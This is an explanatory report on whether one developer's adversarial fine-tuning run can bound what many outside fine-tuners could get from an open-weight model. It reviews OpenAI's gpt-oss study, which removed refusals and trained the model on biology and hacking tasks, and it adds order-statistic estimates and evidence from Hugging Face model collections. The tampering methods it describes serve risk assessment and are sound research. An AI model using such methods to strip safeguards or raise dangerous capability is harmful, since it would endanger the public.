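# Many independent downstream fine-tuning attempts versus one developer elicitation run

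## What a developer's fine-tuning run is used to show

A large language model is a computer program that writes text using billions of learned numbers, called parameters or weights. The developer first sets these numbers by training the model on an enormous body of text (pretraining), then adjusts them in further rounds of training. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller set of examples or tasks to make the model better at them. A hospital might fine-tune a model to write discharge letters, while someone else might fine-tune the same model to break into computers.

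Anyone can fine-tune an open-weight model, because its developer has made the parameters available for public download. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, written for the safety organisation Concordia AI and the developer Z.AI, stress that a company can release a closed model's weights later but cannot withdraw weights it has already released. The company also cannot see who is fine-tuning the copies, or for what purpose. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists fine-tuning for harmful applications among the ways malicious actors can exploit open weights.

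Before releasing a model, some developers fine-tune it on dangerous material and measure how capable it becomes. One such fine-tuning effort is a developer run. It is a form of elicitation, which means getting a model to show the most it can do, whether by fine-tuning, careful prompting or giving it tools such as a web browser. A fine-tuning effort by anyone else, with its own data, method and settings, is an outside attempt.

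### The inability argument

A developer's fine-tuning run is usually used to argue that a model lacks a dangerous ability, such as guiding a novice through making a biological weapon. The developer picks a test that stands in for that ability and sets a danger threshold, the score at which the model would count as too dangerous to release. It then trains the model as hard as it can towards a high score. If the score stays under the threshold, the developer concludes that the model cannot do the dangerous thing even when someone tries to make it. This inability argument suits open weights well because it does not depend on content filters, account bans or trained refusals, all of which an outsider can strip away.

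A fine-tuned model's test score is a lower bound on what its weights can do, but arguing that the model can't reach a dangerous level requires an upper bound. Suppose the danger threshold is 60 and the fine-tuned model scores 50. Measurement error aside, this shows that the model can score at least 50. It doesn't rule out a score of 61 with better data or a better method.

David Krueger, a professor of machine learning at the research institute Mila, told the Canadian House of Commons in February 2026 that tests can reveal that a system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe". Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, quotes him alongside the developer Anthropic's admission the same month that, after extensive testing, it could not confidently rule out that its model Claude Opus 4.6 would help a moderately resourced state programme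 to develop weapons of mass destruction.

Researchers do not always distinguish upper bounds from lower bounds on what a model can do. Tse and colleagues write that ordinary tests give only a lower bound on a model's worst behaviour, while simulated tampering gives "tighter upper bounds". Fine-tuning is a stronger attack than prompting, so a developer's run can serve as a rough ceiling on what people will get out of the model by prompting alone. It gives only a lower bound on what others could achieve by fine-tuning. OpenAI has used both descriptions for a single release. Infosecurity Magazine reported that OpenAI researcher Eric Wallace described the aim of the company's fine-tuning work as a rough "upper bound" on possible harms. In its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI noted that its hacking scores probably "represent lower bounds on model capability", because better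 tools or elicitation could raise them substantially.

To treat the lower bound as a ceiling, the developer has to assume that no outsider has better methods, data or hardware, so outsiders will also fall short where the developer did. OpenAI relied on this assumption when it reported that its model stayed below the threshold "even with robust fine-tuning that leveraged OpenAI's field-leading training stack". The argument is quite persuasive when OpenAI is compared with any one outsider, but less so when it is compared with the best of a large number of outsiders, because only one of their attempts has to exceed OpenAI's result.

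### The gpt-oss study

OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model of about 117 billion parameters, on 5 August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes OpenAI's fine-tuning run before the release. Developers of earlier open-weight models had estimated harm by reporting how often the released version refused unsafe requests. The researchers objected that a determined attacker would use a different version, so they set out to build that version themselves.

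OpenAI's internal safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, tracks three areas of severe risk and defines a level called High in each. A model reaches High in biology if it gives novices meaningful help, beyond what they could find elsewhere, towards creating known biological threats. Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned the model in biology and cybersecurity. They left out the third area, AI that speeds up AI research, because they thought the model was far below High there and a little more fine-tuning would not change that.

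The researchers assumed an adversary with technical expertise, good infrastructure for training models, the means to collect specialist data, and a seven-figure compute budget in US dollars, but without the ability to build a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch. To simulate this adversary, they used OpenAI's own system for reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss extensively this way before the study, so the researchers expected it to improve in particular skills but not to make a leap in general ability. They also removed almost all of the model's tendency to refuse unsafe requests, with little loss of its other abilities.

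For biology, they trained the model to search the web while it reasoned, using a mix of public and in-house question sets. They added a synthetic set on finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, because early experiments had shown that the model lagged furthest behind human experts at this skill. They then ran four in-house tests and compared the results with those of o3, a model that OpenAI offered only through its own services and had already rated below High.

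| Test | What it measures | Expert baseline | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against experts | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tacit Knowledge | Multiple-choice questions on know-how that people rarely write down | 80% | Below | One point above |
| ProtocolQA | Finding errors in published lab protocols | 54% | Below | Below |
| Gryphon Free Response | Long written answers about biological threats | About 20% | Above | Below |
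| TroubleshootingBench | Finding errors in unpublished protocols from working scientists | 36.4% | Below | Below |

The one-point lead on Tacit Knowledge is weak evidence. The researchers worked from a near-final copy of gpt-oss, and in the model card, where OpenAI used the release version, o3 scores higher on that test too.

SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, ran four more tests with OpenAI. On average, the fine-tuned model did about as well as o3 and about 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 (a leading open-weight model at the time) with web browsing. Wallace and colleagues did not fine-tune DeepSeek's model or any other competing model, and they acknowledge that the comparison therefore understates what those models could do at worst.

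The cybersecurity run produced much less. The researchers trained the model on 264 capture-the-flag challenges from high-school, college-level and ungraded sets. In these exercises, the player breaks into a deliberately flawed system to recover a hidden string. The researchers kept a harder professional set for the final test and counted a challenge as solved if any of twelve tries succeeded. Training raised the score on the professional set slightly, within the margin of error, and the model still scored below o3, by three points according to the model card. The researchers also tested models on five simulated computer networks, where the task is to carry out an attack from beginning to end, and no model completed any of them unaided.

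The researchers attribute the small gain partly to the fact that ending refusals and web browsing, which had produced most of the improvement in biology, did not help here. The original model never refused the hacking tests, and the trained one did not try to browse in 74% of cases; browsing turned up something useful in only 4%. Most failures were general ones, such as mismanaging time limits, misusing tools or abandoning a promising approach too early. OpenAI had already trained the model extensively in those general skills, so the team was not surprised that hacking exercises added little. This is a reasonable explanation of why this recipe did not work, but it is weaker evidence about a recipe aimed at the general failings.

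Three additional methods did not change the picture: training on another model's successful solutions, having the model propose several next steps and pick the best, and simply allowing more tries. According to Wallace and colleagues, none of them added more than four percentage points or would have brought gpt-oss level with o3. For the retries they also estimated how far persistence alone could go, by fitting a curve to the share of challenges solved within k tries:

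pass@k = 100 × (1 − (1 − p)^(k^α))

p is the chance that a single try succeeds, and α describes how independent the tries are. If α is 1, they are fully independent, and if it is smaller, later tries add less and less. On the fitted curve, the model would need 367 tries per challenge to solve 75% of the professional set. The researchers thought a well-funded group could make that many tries when searching public code for flaws, but that needing so many would likely deter anyone trying to stay unnoticed on a live system.

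OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, which reviews such results internally, concluded that fine-tuned gpt-oss had not reached High in either area. Alongside this inability argument, OpenAI made a marginal-risk argument that releasing the model would add little risk because other open-weight models already scored at or near the same level in biology. The original abstract of *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* ends with the statement that the results contributed to the decision to release the model. The abstract for the machine-learning conference ICLR 2026 ends instead with the researchers' belief that the "net new harm" is limited, which is the marginal-risk argument.

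An outside reader cannot fully check the inability argument, because OpenAI has not published the danger threshold. METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the method before release and asked for clear criteria for High. OpenAI answered that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, but did not disclose them or the reasoning behind them. The public therefore knows that the fine-tuned model mostly scored below o3 and that o3 was below High, but not how far below High o3 was.

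### Why the run may have fallen short

Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they may not have reached the model's maximum capability, for three reasons. Their training sets were small and patchy. The hacking exercises, for example, covered cryptography well but included no real-world flaws unknown to defenders. Their tools were limited to a browser and a command line, although other researchers had got better results from setups in which a model tracks its progress and delegates parts of the job to helper models. They also did no further pretraining, which an outsider could use to try to teach the model the hazardous biology that OpenAI had filtered out of its original training text.

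The researchers have some evidence against the last worry. OpenAI's o4-mini is about as good as gpt-oss on general tests, and OpenAI had not cut back the biology in o4-mini's training text in the same way. If the missing text mattered much, o4-mini should have done better than gpt-oss on the biology tests once both models had stopped refusing, but it did not. The researchers cautiously infer that more biology pretraining may bring no quick gains. The evidence comes from comparing two different models, though, and nobody in the study did the extra pretraining.

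In an outside review, METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang submitted 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11. Among other changes, it added training data on protocol errors and a new test whose answers were not already online. It declined to apply a stronger best-of-several method across all the tests, saying it expected little benefit. METR could recommend only what OpenAI could carry out within 14 business days, and nobody asked it to consider actors with more resources than OpenAI had assumed. METR gives the example of a biology start-up that retrains the model heavily for its own purposes and then publishes the weights for others to build on. OpenAI's threat model excludes such a company. The study therefore partly assumed that no outsider is better equipped than the developer, so its results cannot be used to support that premise.

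The study also doesn't estimate how much results would differ between efforts. Its error bars come from resampling the test results. In the hacking tests, for instance, the researchers randomly resampled the model's recorded attempts at each challenge, recomputed the score many times and took the range. This range shows how much a finished model's score might vary if it took the same test again. It doesn't include the variation that would arise if another team used different data or a different training method, or if the same team repeated the training from the start. OpenAI's staff adjusted the training settings in search of the best performance, so they must have seen some variation, but they report only the final models' results, not the spread.

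Wallace and colleagues' retry curve shows how success grows with the number of tries by one fine-tuned model, allowing for tries that resemble each other. They did no such calculation for repeated fine-tuning, which is what happens after an open release. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) report in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that people were downloading gpt-oss-120b more than three million times a month. Most of them will never fine-tune anything, let alone for harm. Still, Tse and colleagues seem right that a developer has to reason about a distribution of possible downstream variants, and a single developer run supplies one point in that distribution.

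### Later studies of the same kind

Developers have rarely published runs of this sort. Casper and colleagues wrote in their 2026 review that, to their knowledge, gpt-oss was the only frontier open-weight model for which anyone had reported adversarial fine-tuning before release. The technical reports for most comparable models did not cover tampering.

At least one more developer, Thinking Machines Lab, has since reported a fine-tuning study. It released its open-weight model Inkling on 15 July 2026 under a licence that lets anyone modify it. *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026), which the company published two weeks later, describes three kinds of testing: the company's own evaluations, trials by four outside organisations, and a fine-tuning study "to elicit worst-case capabilities". NVIDIA, which also hosts the model, mentions versions with refusals suppressed, which were used to estimate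 what Inkling could do without its safeguards.

Thinking Machines Lab concluded from its tests that releasing Inkling was unlikely to add material risk beyond what existing open-weight models already posed. This marginal claim can hold even if an outsider later gets much more capability out of Inkling than the company did, provided the same outsider could have done as much with a model already in circulation. An inability argument, by contrast, fails if a single outside attempt exceeds the danger threshold. Wallace and colleagues saw a weakness in marginal claims too, because a series of releases that each add only a little could bring open models up to the High level without any one of them standing out.

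Thinking Machines Lab changed the release order for its next model, Inkling 2 Small. On 5 November 2026, it made the model available for use and fine-tuning through its own service but kept the weights closed. It planned to publish them the following week, once outside safety testing was complete (*Introducing Inkling 2 Small*, 2026). Tse and colleagues describe a similar sequence for Z.AI's GLM-5.3, which vetted security partners examined before the full weights were released. They also hold that testing under adversarial fine-tuning should be required before any open-weight release.

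## Why the best of many attempts tends to beat a single run

Suppose a developer fine-tunes its model once before release, and N outsiders later fine-tune it once each with the same aim. If N is large, an outsider probably gets the highest score. When no attempt has an advantage, this follows from the fact that outsiders make N of the N + 1 attempts. When the developer has an advantage, the answer depends on how large that advantage is compared with the differences among the outsiders' scores.

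### Who is likely to come first

The first assumption is that nothing known beforehand makes any of the N + 1 attempts likelier to win than another. Statisticians call such attempts exchangeable. Kuchibhotla (2020), in *Exchangeability, Conformal Prediction, and Rank Tests*, formally defines random quantities as exchangeable if shuffling their labels leaves their joint probability distribution unchanged.

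If there are no ties, exactly one of the N + 1 attempts has the highest score. Exchangeability gives each attempt the same chance of being that one, 1/(N + 1). The developer made one of the attempts, so the outsiders share the remaining probability:

chance that the best attempt is an outside one = N / (N + 1)

If every attempt is equally likely to be the best, the chance that an outside attempt beats a single developer run is 90% with nine outside attempts and 99% with 99. If the developer makes K runs against N outside attempts, the chance that the best result comes from outside is N/(N + K). With 10 developer runs and 200 outside attempts, that is 200/210, or about 95%. For even odds, the developer would need as many runs as all the outsiders combined.

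The result holds for any distribution of scores, whether they cluster around an average or most are poor and a few excellent, because every ranking of exchangeable quantities is equally likely, as Kuchibhotla proves. The attempts don't have to be independent either. Kuchibhotla gives the example of quantities that are each the sum of a private random part and a random part common to all. The common part shifts every quantity by the same amount, so it doesn't change their order. Attempts on one model are a bit like this, since they all start from the same weights, and a model that happens to learn well will raise every score.

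Ties make a small difference. They can happen on OpenAI's TroubleshootingBench, for example, because it has 52 questions, so a single pass through it can produce only 53 different scores. When ties are possible, the chance that some outsider matches or beats the developer is at least N/(N + 1), and the chance that one strictly beats it is at most N/(N + 1).

A developer could also use the ranking result as evidence that its run was not exchangeable with the others. *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection* (2026) uses an item's rank among exchangeable items as a p-value, the probability of a result at least that extreme if the items are exchangeable. If the developer's run came first among 100 attempts on the same model, which would have a 1% chance of happening if the runs were exchangeable, a reviewer would have good reason to think the developer was better.

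### How far ahead the best attempt is likely to be

An outsider will probably win, but the win hardly matters if the margin is a tenth of a point. The likely margin depends on how scores vary.

Let F(y) be the probability that a single attempt scores y or less. The best of N attempts scores y or less only if all N of them do. If the attempts are independent, their probabilities multiply, so the best of N has the distribution F(y)^N. Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019), in *Show Your Work*, derive this formula for a familiar problem in machine learning: researchers try many training settings and report the best, so the reported score depends on how many they tried. The same reasoning gives the chance of crossing a danger threshold. If one attempt reaches the threshold with probability p, then

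chance that at least one of N attempts reaches it = 1 − (1 − p)^N

In a hypothetical test, scores from outside attempts are normally distributed with an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 4, and the danger threshold is 60. The threshold is 2.5 standard deviations above the average, so a single attempt has a 0.6% chance of reaching it.

The expected best of N normal scores has no simple formula, but computers can calculate it by numerical integration. The web page *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* compares ways of doing this and lists values for up to 200 draws. *Sharp Fixed n Bounds and Asymptotic Expansions* (DasGupta, Lahiri and Stoyanov, 2014) gives values for larger numbers of draws. Multiplying one of these values by the standard deviation of a test's scores and adding their average gives the expected best score on that test.

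| Outside attempts | Expected best, in standard deviations above the average | Expected best score | Chance that at least one reaches 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 50 | 0.6% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 56 | 6% |
| 100 | 2.51 | 60 | 46% |
| 500 | 3.04 | 62 | 96% |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 63 | 99.8% |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 65 | Over 99.9% |

With 100 attempts, the expected best score is almost exactly 60, but the chance of reaching 60 is a little under half. This is because occasional very high results pull the mean best score above the median. Reaching 60 becomes more likely than not at 112 attempts.

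The expected best rises quickly at first, then more slowly. Going from 10 attempts to 100 adds nearly four points, and going from 1,000 to 10,000 adds about two and a half. An evaluator can therefore be wrong about the number of attempts by a factor of ten and still be only a few points off on the expected best. *Extremes and Records* (Sabhapandit, 2019) derives the rule that for large N, the best of N normal scores lies about √(2 ln N) standard deviations above the average, and shows that the best grows faster with N when the distribution has heavier tails. DasGupta and colleagues warn against using this rule for realistic values of N. For 10,000 attempts it gives 4.29 instead of 3.85, almost two points too high on the invented test. They recommend a much better approximation, the score that a single attempt would exceed with probability 0.56/N.

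The best score also varies less than one might expect. In SAS's *Extreme values* (2019), the statistician Rick Wicklin simulated 5,000 samples of 1,000 normal values each and recorded the highest value in each sample. About half of these highest values were between 3.0 and 3.4 standard deviations above the average, and the lowest was 2.3 above it. On the invented test, the best of 1,000 attempts would therefore score between 62 and 64 about half the time, and the lowest best score across the 5,000 samples would be about 59.

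A developer that has seen its own score can better estimate the odds of being beaten only if it also knows how outsiders tend to score. If its run was average, at 50, each outsider has a 50% chance of beating it, and the chance that at least one of ten will do so is 99.9%. If its run was lucky, at 57, each outsider has only a 4% chance, but the chance that at least one of 100 will beat it is still 98%. With a single run, the developer can't tell whether its score was average or lucky.

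These figures assume independent attempts, and the gap shrinks when outsiders copy one another's data and methods. If every attempt is nearly identical, an outsider is still as likely to come first as when attempts are independent, but the winning margin is close to zero.

### When the developer is better resourced

A developer can reply that its run isn't exchangeable with anyone else's because it has better researchers, data and computers. OpenAI claimed this kind of advantage when it called its training stack "field-leading". If the claim is true, the N/(N + 1) result no longer applies, since exchangeable attempts must all have the same distribution of scores. But the formula for the best of N still applies, and it shows how large the advantage has to be for the developer's single run to match the best of N outside attempts.

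Suppose outsiders' scores are normally distributed and the developer's result lies d standard deviations above their average. If Φ(d) is the probability that one outsider scores below the developer, then at least one of N outsiders beats the developer with probability 1 − Φ(d)^N. When d is 3, a single outsider has only about one chance in 740 of beating the developer, but the probability that at least one of 1,000 outsiders does is 74%. About 513 attempts give even odds.

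However, an outsider can beat the developer without reaching the danger threshold of 60. If a developer with a large advantage scores only 50, the outsiders' average must be well below 50, which makes them less likely to reach 60. The last column in the table below assumes a developer score of 50 and an outside standard deviation of 4.

| Developer's lead over the outside average, in standard deviations | Outside attempts for even odds of beating the developer | Chance that one of 1,000 beats the developer | Chance that one of 1,000 reaches 60 |
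|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | Over 99.9% | 99.8% |
| 1 | 4 | Over 99.9% | 21% |
| 2 | 30 | Over 99.9% | 0.3% |
| 3 | 513 | 74% | 0.002% |
| 4 | About 22,000 | 3% | Practically zero |

The inability argument would therefore still hold here if the developer led by two or three standard deviations, even though somebody would probably beat it. This is the best case for the reply, but to establish it the developer has to show, not just be confident, that its lead is that large and that the outsiders' scores vary that little.

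The chance that at least one outsider reaches the threshold depends heavily on how much outsiders' scores vary. Suppose a developer scored 50 and 1,000 outsiders average 46. If the outsiders' standard deviation is 4, there is a 21% chance that at least one reaches the threshold. If it is 6, at least one almost certainly will.

A developer who is far ahead of the average outsider may also not be ahead of the strongest ones. Tse and colleagues sort the people who might modify an open-weight model into four groups: ordinary users, skilled developers working on a single machine, professional teams, and well-resourced actors whose expertise, data, money and computing power are comparable to a developer's. The developer may be far ahead of the first three groups but level with the fourth. If so, and nine actors in the fourth group each make one attempt, there is a 90% chance that at least one beats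 a single developer run. Attempts by weaker outsiders can only raise that chance. Everyone else may then benefit, because a capable team can publish its modified version for ordinary users to download, as Tse and colleagues point out.

The developer might answer that anyone with equal resources could build a comparable model and wouldn't need this one. That may be a good argument about marginal risk, but it doesn't show that the released model can't do the dangerous task.

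A method with a worse average can still produce the best result when there are many attempts. Dodge and colleagues compared two methods of classifying sentences by sentiment, trying 50 random settings of each. With fewer than ten tries, the simpler method, logistic regression, had the higher expected best score. With more tries, a neural network overtook it, because its results varied more and its good settings scored higher. A developer with time for only a few runs may sensibly choose the more dependable method, while many outsiders will also try the erratic ones.

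The reply is stronger when there are few outside attempts. Tse and colleagues note that fine-tuning the largest open-weight models takes substantial computing power and expertise, which rules out most people. But those who can still do it are the people with resources closest to the developer's, so when there are fewer attempts, the developer's lead also tends to be smaller.

It is also stronger when the choice of method makes little difference. In OpenAI's hacking tests, the extra methods its researchers tried added little. In biology, Wallace and colleagues also had the model answer each question of the Tacit Knowledge test several times and took the most common answer, which did not improve its score. These results are some evidence of a small spread, but one team produced them all from the same model with much the same data and tools. Unrelated teams would probably differ more.

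Finally, the model may have a hard ceiling. If no amount of fine-tuning could lift it above 56 on the invented test, a million attempts would leave it below 60, and no one could beat a developer that had already reached 56. The ceiling is hard to recognise, because a run that stops improving may have reached the limit of the model or only that of the training data and method. Several quite different methods that all stall at the same score are better evidence of a ceiling than one, but the true limit may still be somewhat higher. *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work* (Tang, Lee and colleagues, 2020) notes that when scores vary continuously, a sample never contains the highest possible value.

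### Differences in recipe and differences in luck

All these estimates depend on the standard deviation of outside attempts, and a developer can easily measure the wrong one. A number called the random seed fixes the random choices in training, such as the order of the training examples. A developer that repeats its run with new seeds measures only how much results vary by chance for one recipe. Outside attempts also differ in their data, methods and settings.

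If these sources of variation are independent, their variances (the squares of the standard deviations) add up:

total variance = variance from data and method + variance from seeds

Suppose seeds alone produce a standard deviation of 1 point on the invented test. Differences in data and method must then contribute a standard deviation of about 3.9 points to the total of 4. A developer that only repeated its own recipe would measure a standard deviation of 1 point and expect the best of 1,000 attempts to score about 53. With the full standard deviation of 4 points, the expected best is 63, which is over the threshold.

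Measurements of seed effects range from trivial to very large. In *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026), changing only the fine-tuning seed moved the average score on a set of language tasks by 0.4 to 0.6 points for each of three models. That comparison used just two seeds. Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025), in *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning*, fine-tuned RoBERTa-large, an older language model, with five seeds on each of 13 tasks. The standard deviation of accuracy was 0.07 points on one task and 18 on another. (The researchers call this figure a variance, but their formula takes the square root.)

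Average accuracy on that task, which has two possible answers, was 69.6%, so the 18-point spread suggests that some runs failed and did little better than guessing, not that lucky seeds produced exceptional models. Failed runs increase the standard deviation without raising the best score, so putting 18 points into the normal formula would greatly overestimate the maximum. An evaluator needs to look instead at how far the good runs rise above the rest.

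Seeds can also affect a model's willingness to give harmful answers. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) compared groups of five models that differed only in their seeds. In the most extreme case, a small Llama model's harmfulness score ranged from 0.73 to 0.82. The score measures compliance, though, and a model can comply with a dangerous request but be too weak to help. Both RoBERTa-large and this Llama model are also far smaller than gpt-oss-120b, so neither result shows how much seeds would matter in a serious attempt to make a frontier model dangerous.

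The distinction affects how much a developer gains from extra runs. Ten runs of one recipe with different seeds count as fewer than ten in the N/(N + K) formula, because they resemble one another more than they resemble the outside attempts, and a poor recipe lowers the scores of all ten. On the invented test, the expected best of ten runs would be 51.5 if they all repeated an average recipe, and 56 if their recipes varied as much as the outsiders'.

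## What public collections of fine-tuned models show

Public data give some idea of how much outside attempts differ. Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models, hosts more than two million models, including large groups that different people fine-tuned from the same open-weight model. Most of these models have nothing to do with dangerous skills, so they are evidence about fine-tuning in general.

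### Two thousand versions of four models

*Discovering Hidden Gems in Model Repositories* (Kahana, Horwitz and Hoshen, 2026) tested just over 2,000 versions of four models: Qwen2.5 3B, Qwen2.5 7B, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. These models have about 3 to 8 billion parameters, far fewer than gpt-oss-120b.

For each model, the researchers picked 400 full fine-tunes and, where enough existed, 400 adapters, which are small sets of extra parameters trained while the original weights stay fixed. Each group consisted of the 300 most popular and 100 chosen at random. Many failed to download or run, leaving 280 to 650 versions of each model. Each version answered 2,500 questions, split evenly among science, common-sense puzzles, general knowledge, Python programming and grade-school mathematics.

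| Family | Versions tested | Average version | Best official version | Best available version | Rank of the official version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 280 | 43.1% | 55.6% | 69.6% | 62nd |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 617 | 60.1% | 71.3% | 74.7% | 41st |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 479 | 58.8% | 71.6% | 73.2% | About 56th |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 650 | 59.9% | 78.3% | 79.1% | 30th |

The official versions, which come from the models' own developers, beat between 78% and 95% of the versions tested. If scores were normally distributed, the official versions would be 0.8 to 1.7 standard deviations above the average, and even one at 1.7 would have only an even chance of beating the best of 15 outside attempts. But Kahana and colleagues found that most uploads were weak or broken, and that the vast majority scored more than 10% below the best. Because the real distribution is this lopsided, the average and standard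 deviation are poor guides to the top scores.

The gain over the official version was smaller when the official version scored higher. It was 14 points for Mistral 7B but less than one for Qwen2.5 7B. Four families are too few to establish a pattern, and a high score leaves less room for improvement. Still, fine-tuning could plausibly help most where the developer had left the most undone. In that case gpt-oss, which OpenAI had already trained extensively, would probably behave more like Qwen2.5 7B than like Mistral 7B. The starting model also mattered a great deal. The best of the 280 Mistral versions scored almost nine points below the official Qwen2.5 7B.

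Some skills improved much more than the overall score. In mathematics, the best Llama version scored 96.0%, compared with 83.2% for the official one, and the best Mistral version scored 80.7%, nearly double the official version's 40.6%. The best Qwen2.5 3B version scored 89.0%, almost as high as the official 7B version.

### How closely this resembles a developer run

The official versions in the comparison were general products, not attempts to get the highest possible score in one skill. The Llama result therefore measures how much a general product can gain from specialising. A developer run aimed at mathematics would presumably have captured some, perhaps most, of that gain. But not all the outsiders were aiming at these tests either, so a few hundred people who were might have done better than the best version in the study.

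The winner of the Llama mathematics comparison came from NVIDIA, which belongs with the well-resourced actors in Tse and colleagues' fourth group rather than with typical outsiders. Its success is good evidence that such actors fine-tune other companies' models and publish the results, but not that hundreds of amateurs will collectively outdo a large developer. In the Qwen2.5 7B family, the outsiders who made the best programming versions all built on the developer's own version specialised for coding.

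The scoring rules may also have favoured some fine-tunes. Kahana and colleagues cut off answers to multiple-choice and other short questions after 50 tokens (words or pieces of words), and mathematics and programming answers after 512. A model that reasons at length can be cut off before it answers, so a version trained to be brief may score higher without being more capable. The researchers removed a similar handicap by running every model with and without its system prompt, the standing instructions that come with it, and keeping the better result on each test.

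Training on questions that resemble the test can also raise a score by more than the underlying skill improves. NVIDIA's documentation for its mathematics model reports a result on the same test that Kahana and colleagues used. NVIDIA therefore knew about the test, but that doesn't mean it trained on similar questions.

### Why the best versions go unnoticed

On Hugging Face, 0.0015% of the models account for 95% of downloads. Kahana and colleagues tested whether this is because users have found the best models and settled on them. They looked for "hidden gems", which are versions outside the most-downloaded 1% of their family that score in the top 1% and beat every version in the most-downloaded group. They found one for each of the five skills and for overall performance in all four families, 24 in total.

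"Outside the most-downloaded 1%" is a loose definition of obscurity, since in a group of a few hundred it excludes only a handful of models. But some winners really were obscure. For example, the best overall Llama version had orders of magnitude fewer downloads than the official one.

Users could hardly have found most of these models by reading their documentation. Of the 24 winners, 19 had no performance figures, and three had results only for South-East Asian languages. The other two had relevant documentation. One was NVIDIA's mathematics model, and the other was a version of Qwen2.5 3B that won the Python test, though its documentation gave scores for Fortran.

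*Learning From the Best* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared popular and unpopular models among 66,909 on Hugging Face and found that the popular ones had longer descriptions, more code examples and more links to papers and software. A statistical model could tell popular from unpopular models fairly well using such features, without any test scores. The study shows only an association, and people may write better documentation for a model because it is already popular. It also left out models with fewer than two likes, which are the most likely to be overlooked.

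An evaluator who samples only the popular versions of an earlier model may therefore miss its best ones. Whether a version that nobody notices adds to the risk is a separate question, but someone who wants the best version can find it with fairly little testing. Kahana and colleagues designed a search that tests every version on a few questions, keeps the best 100, and then repeatedly tests the remaining versions on more questions and drops the weaker ones. Using an average of 50 questions per version instead of 2,500, the search found a version that ranked, on average, between first and fourth in its family.

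### The selection effect

When many models are tested, the one with the highest score is usually both good and lucky, so its score tends to overstate its true ability. This upward bias, called the selection effect, grows with the number of models and the amount of chance in the test.

If a model can answer a proportion p of all possible questions, its score on n randomly chosen ones has a standard error of

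√(p(1 − p)/n)

For a score near 79% on 2,500 questions, the standard error is about 0.8 percentage points. The difference between two such scores has a standard error about 1.4 times as large if their errors are independent. The table applies this to the overall gains in Kahana and colleagues' study.

| Family | Gain over the official version | Standard error of the gain | Gain in standard errors |
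|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 14.0 points | 1.4 points | 10.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.4 points | 1.3 points | 2.7 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 1.6 points | 1.3 points | 1.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.8 points | 1.2 points | 0.7 |

The Qwen2.5 7B gain could easily be noise. It amounts to 20 questions out of 2,500, and all 29 versions that outscored the official one did so by 20 questions or fewer. If 30 models were equally good and their errors were independent, the highest score would on average be 1.7 points above their true level, about twice the observed gain. Noise can't explain the 14-point Mistral gain, because even if all 280 versions were equally good, picking the highest score would add less than three points.

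These standard errors are only approximate, because the models all answered the same questions. In a paired comparison, only the questions that one model gets right and the other gets wrong count. If there were 250 such questions between the winning Qwen version and the official one, the winner must have got 135 of them right and the official version 115. The standard error of the gain would then be about 0.6 points instead of 1.2. If there were only 100, it would be 0.4, and the gain would be two standard errors. That would be fairly good evidence of a real gain if the two models had been chosen in advance, but it is much weaker evidence when the winner is the top scorer out of 650.

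Small tests make the selection effect much worse. Suppose outsiders' true scores on the invented test average 50 with a standard deviation of 4, as before, but the test adds measurement error with a standard deviation of 3, as a test of about 280 questions would. Since variances add, the measured scores have a standard deviation of 5, and the best of 1,000 will average 66. But only 16/25 of the variance in measured scores comes from differences in true scores, so the top scorer's true score will average just over 60. The best true score among the 1,000 will average 63, and it often belongs to a different model whose measurement error was less favorable.

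Retesting the winner on fresh questions gives an unbiased measure of its ability, because its luck on the old questions doesn't carry over. In the example, the new score would average 60, which is the winner's true ability but three points below that of the best model in the group. An evaluator who wants the maximum should therefore retest a shortlist. Choosing the best of the shortlist brings back a smaller selection effect, which can be removed by testing that model on a third set of questions.

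Kahana and colleagues chose and scored their winners on the same 2,500 questions. The Mistral winner's lead is so large that a few hundred fresh questions would confirm it. For the Qwen2.5 7B winner, establishing a true gain of 0.8 points at two standard errors would take over 6,000 fresh questions if the two versions disagree on a tenth of them. Dangerous-capability tests are often far too small to establish a gain of that size. On the 52 questions of TroubleshootingBench, a single pass by a model that scores about 36% has a standard error of nearly seven points.

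An inflated maximum at least makes a safety claim more cautious, but it exaggerates the outsiders' lead over developers.

### Contests with equal computing power

Contest entrants, unlike people who upload models to Hugging Face, are all trying to do well on the same test. The LLM Efficiency Challenge at NeurIPS 2023, a machine-learning conference, gave each team 24 hours on a single graphics processor to fine-tune a model from an approved list, with separate tracks for two types of processor. *NeurIPS 2023 LLM Efficiency Fine-tuning Competition* (Saroufim, Perlitz and colleagues, 2025) reports 182 teams and 225 submissions, and estimates that a fine-tune good enough to win cost as little as $7 to $20 in rented computing. The models are now old, so the results are useful mainly for showing how much teams with equal computing power can differ.

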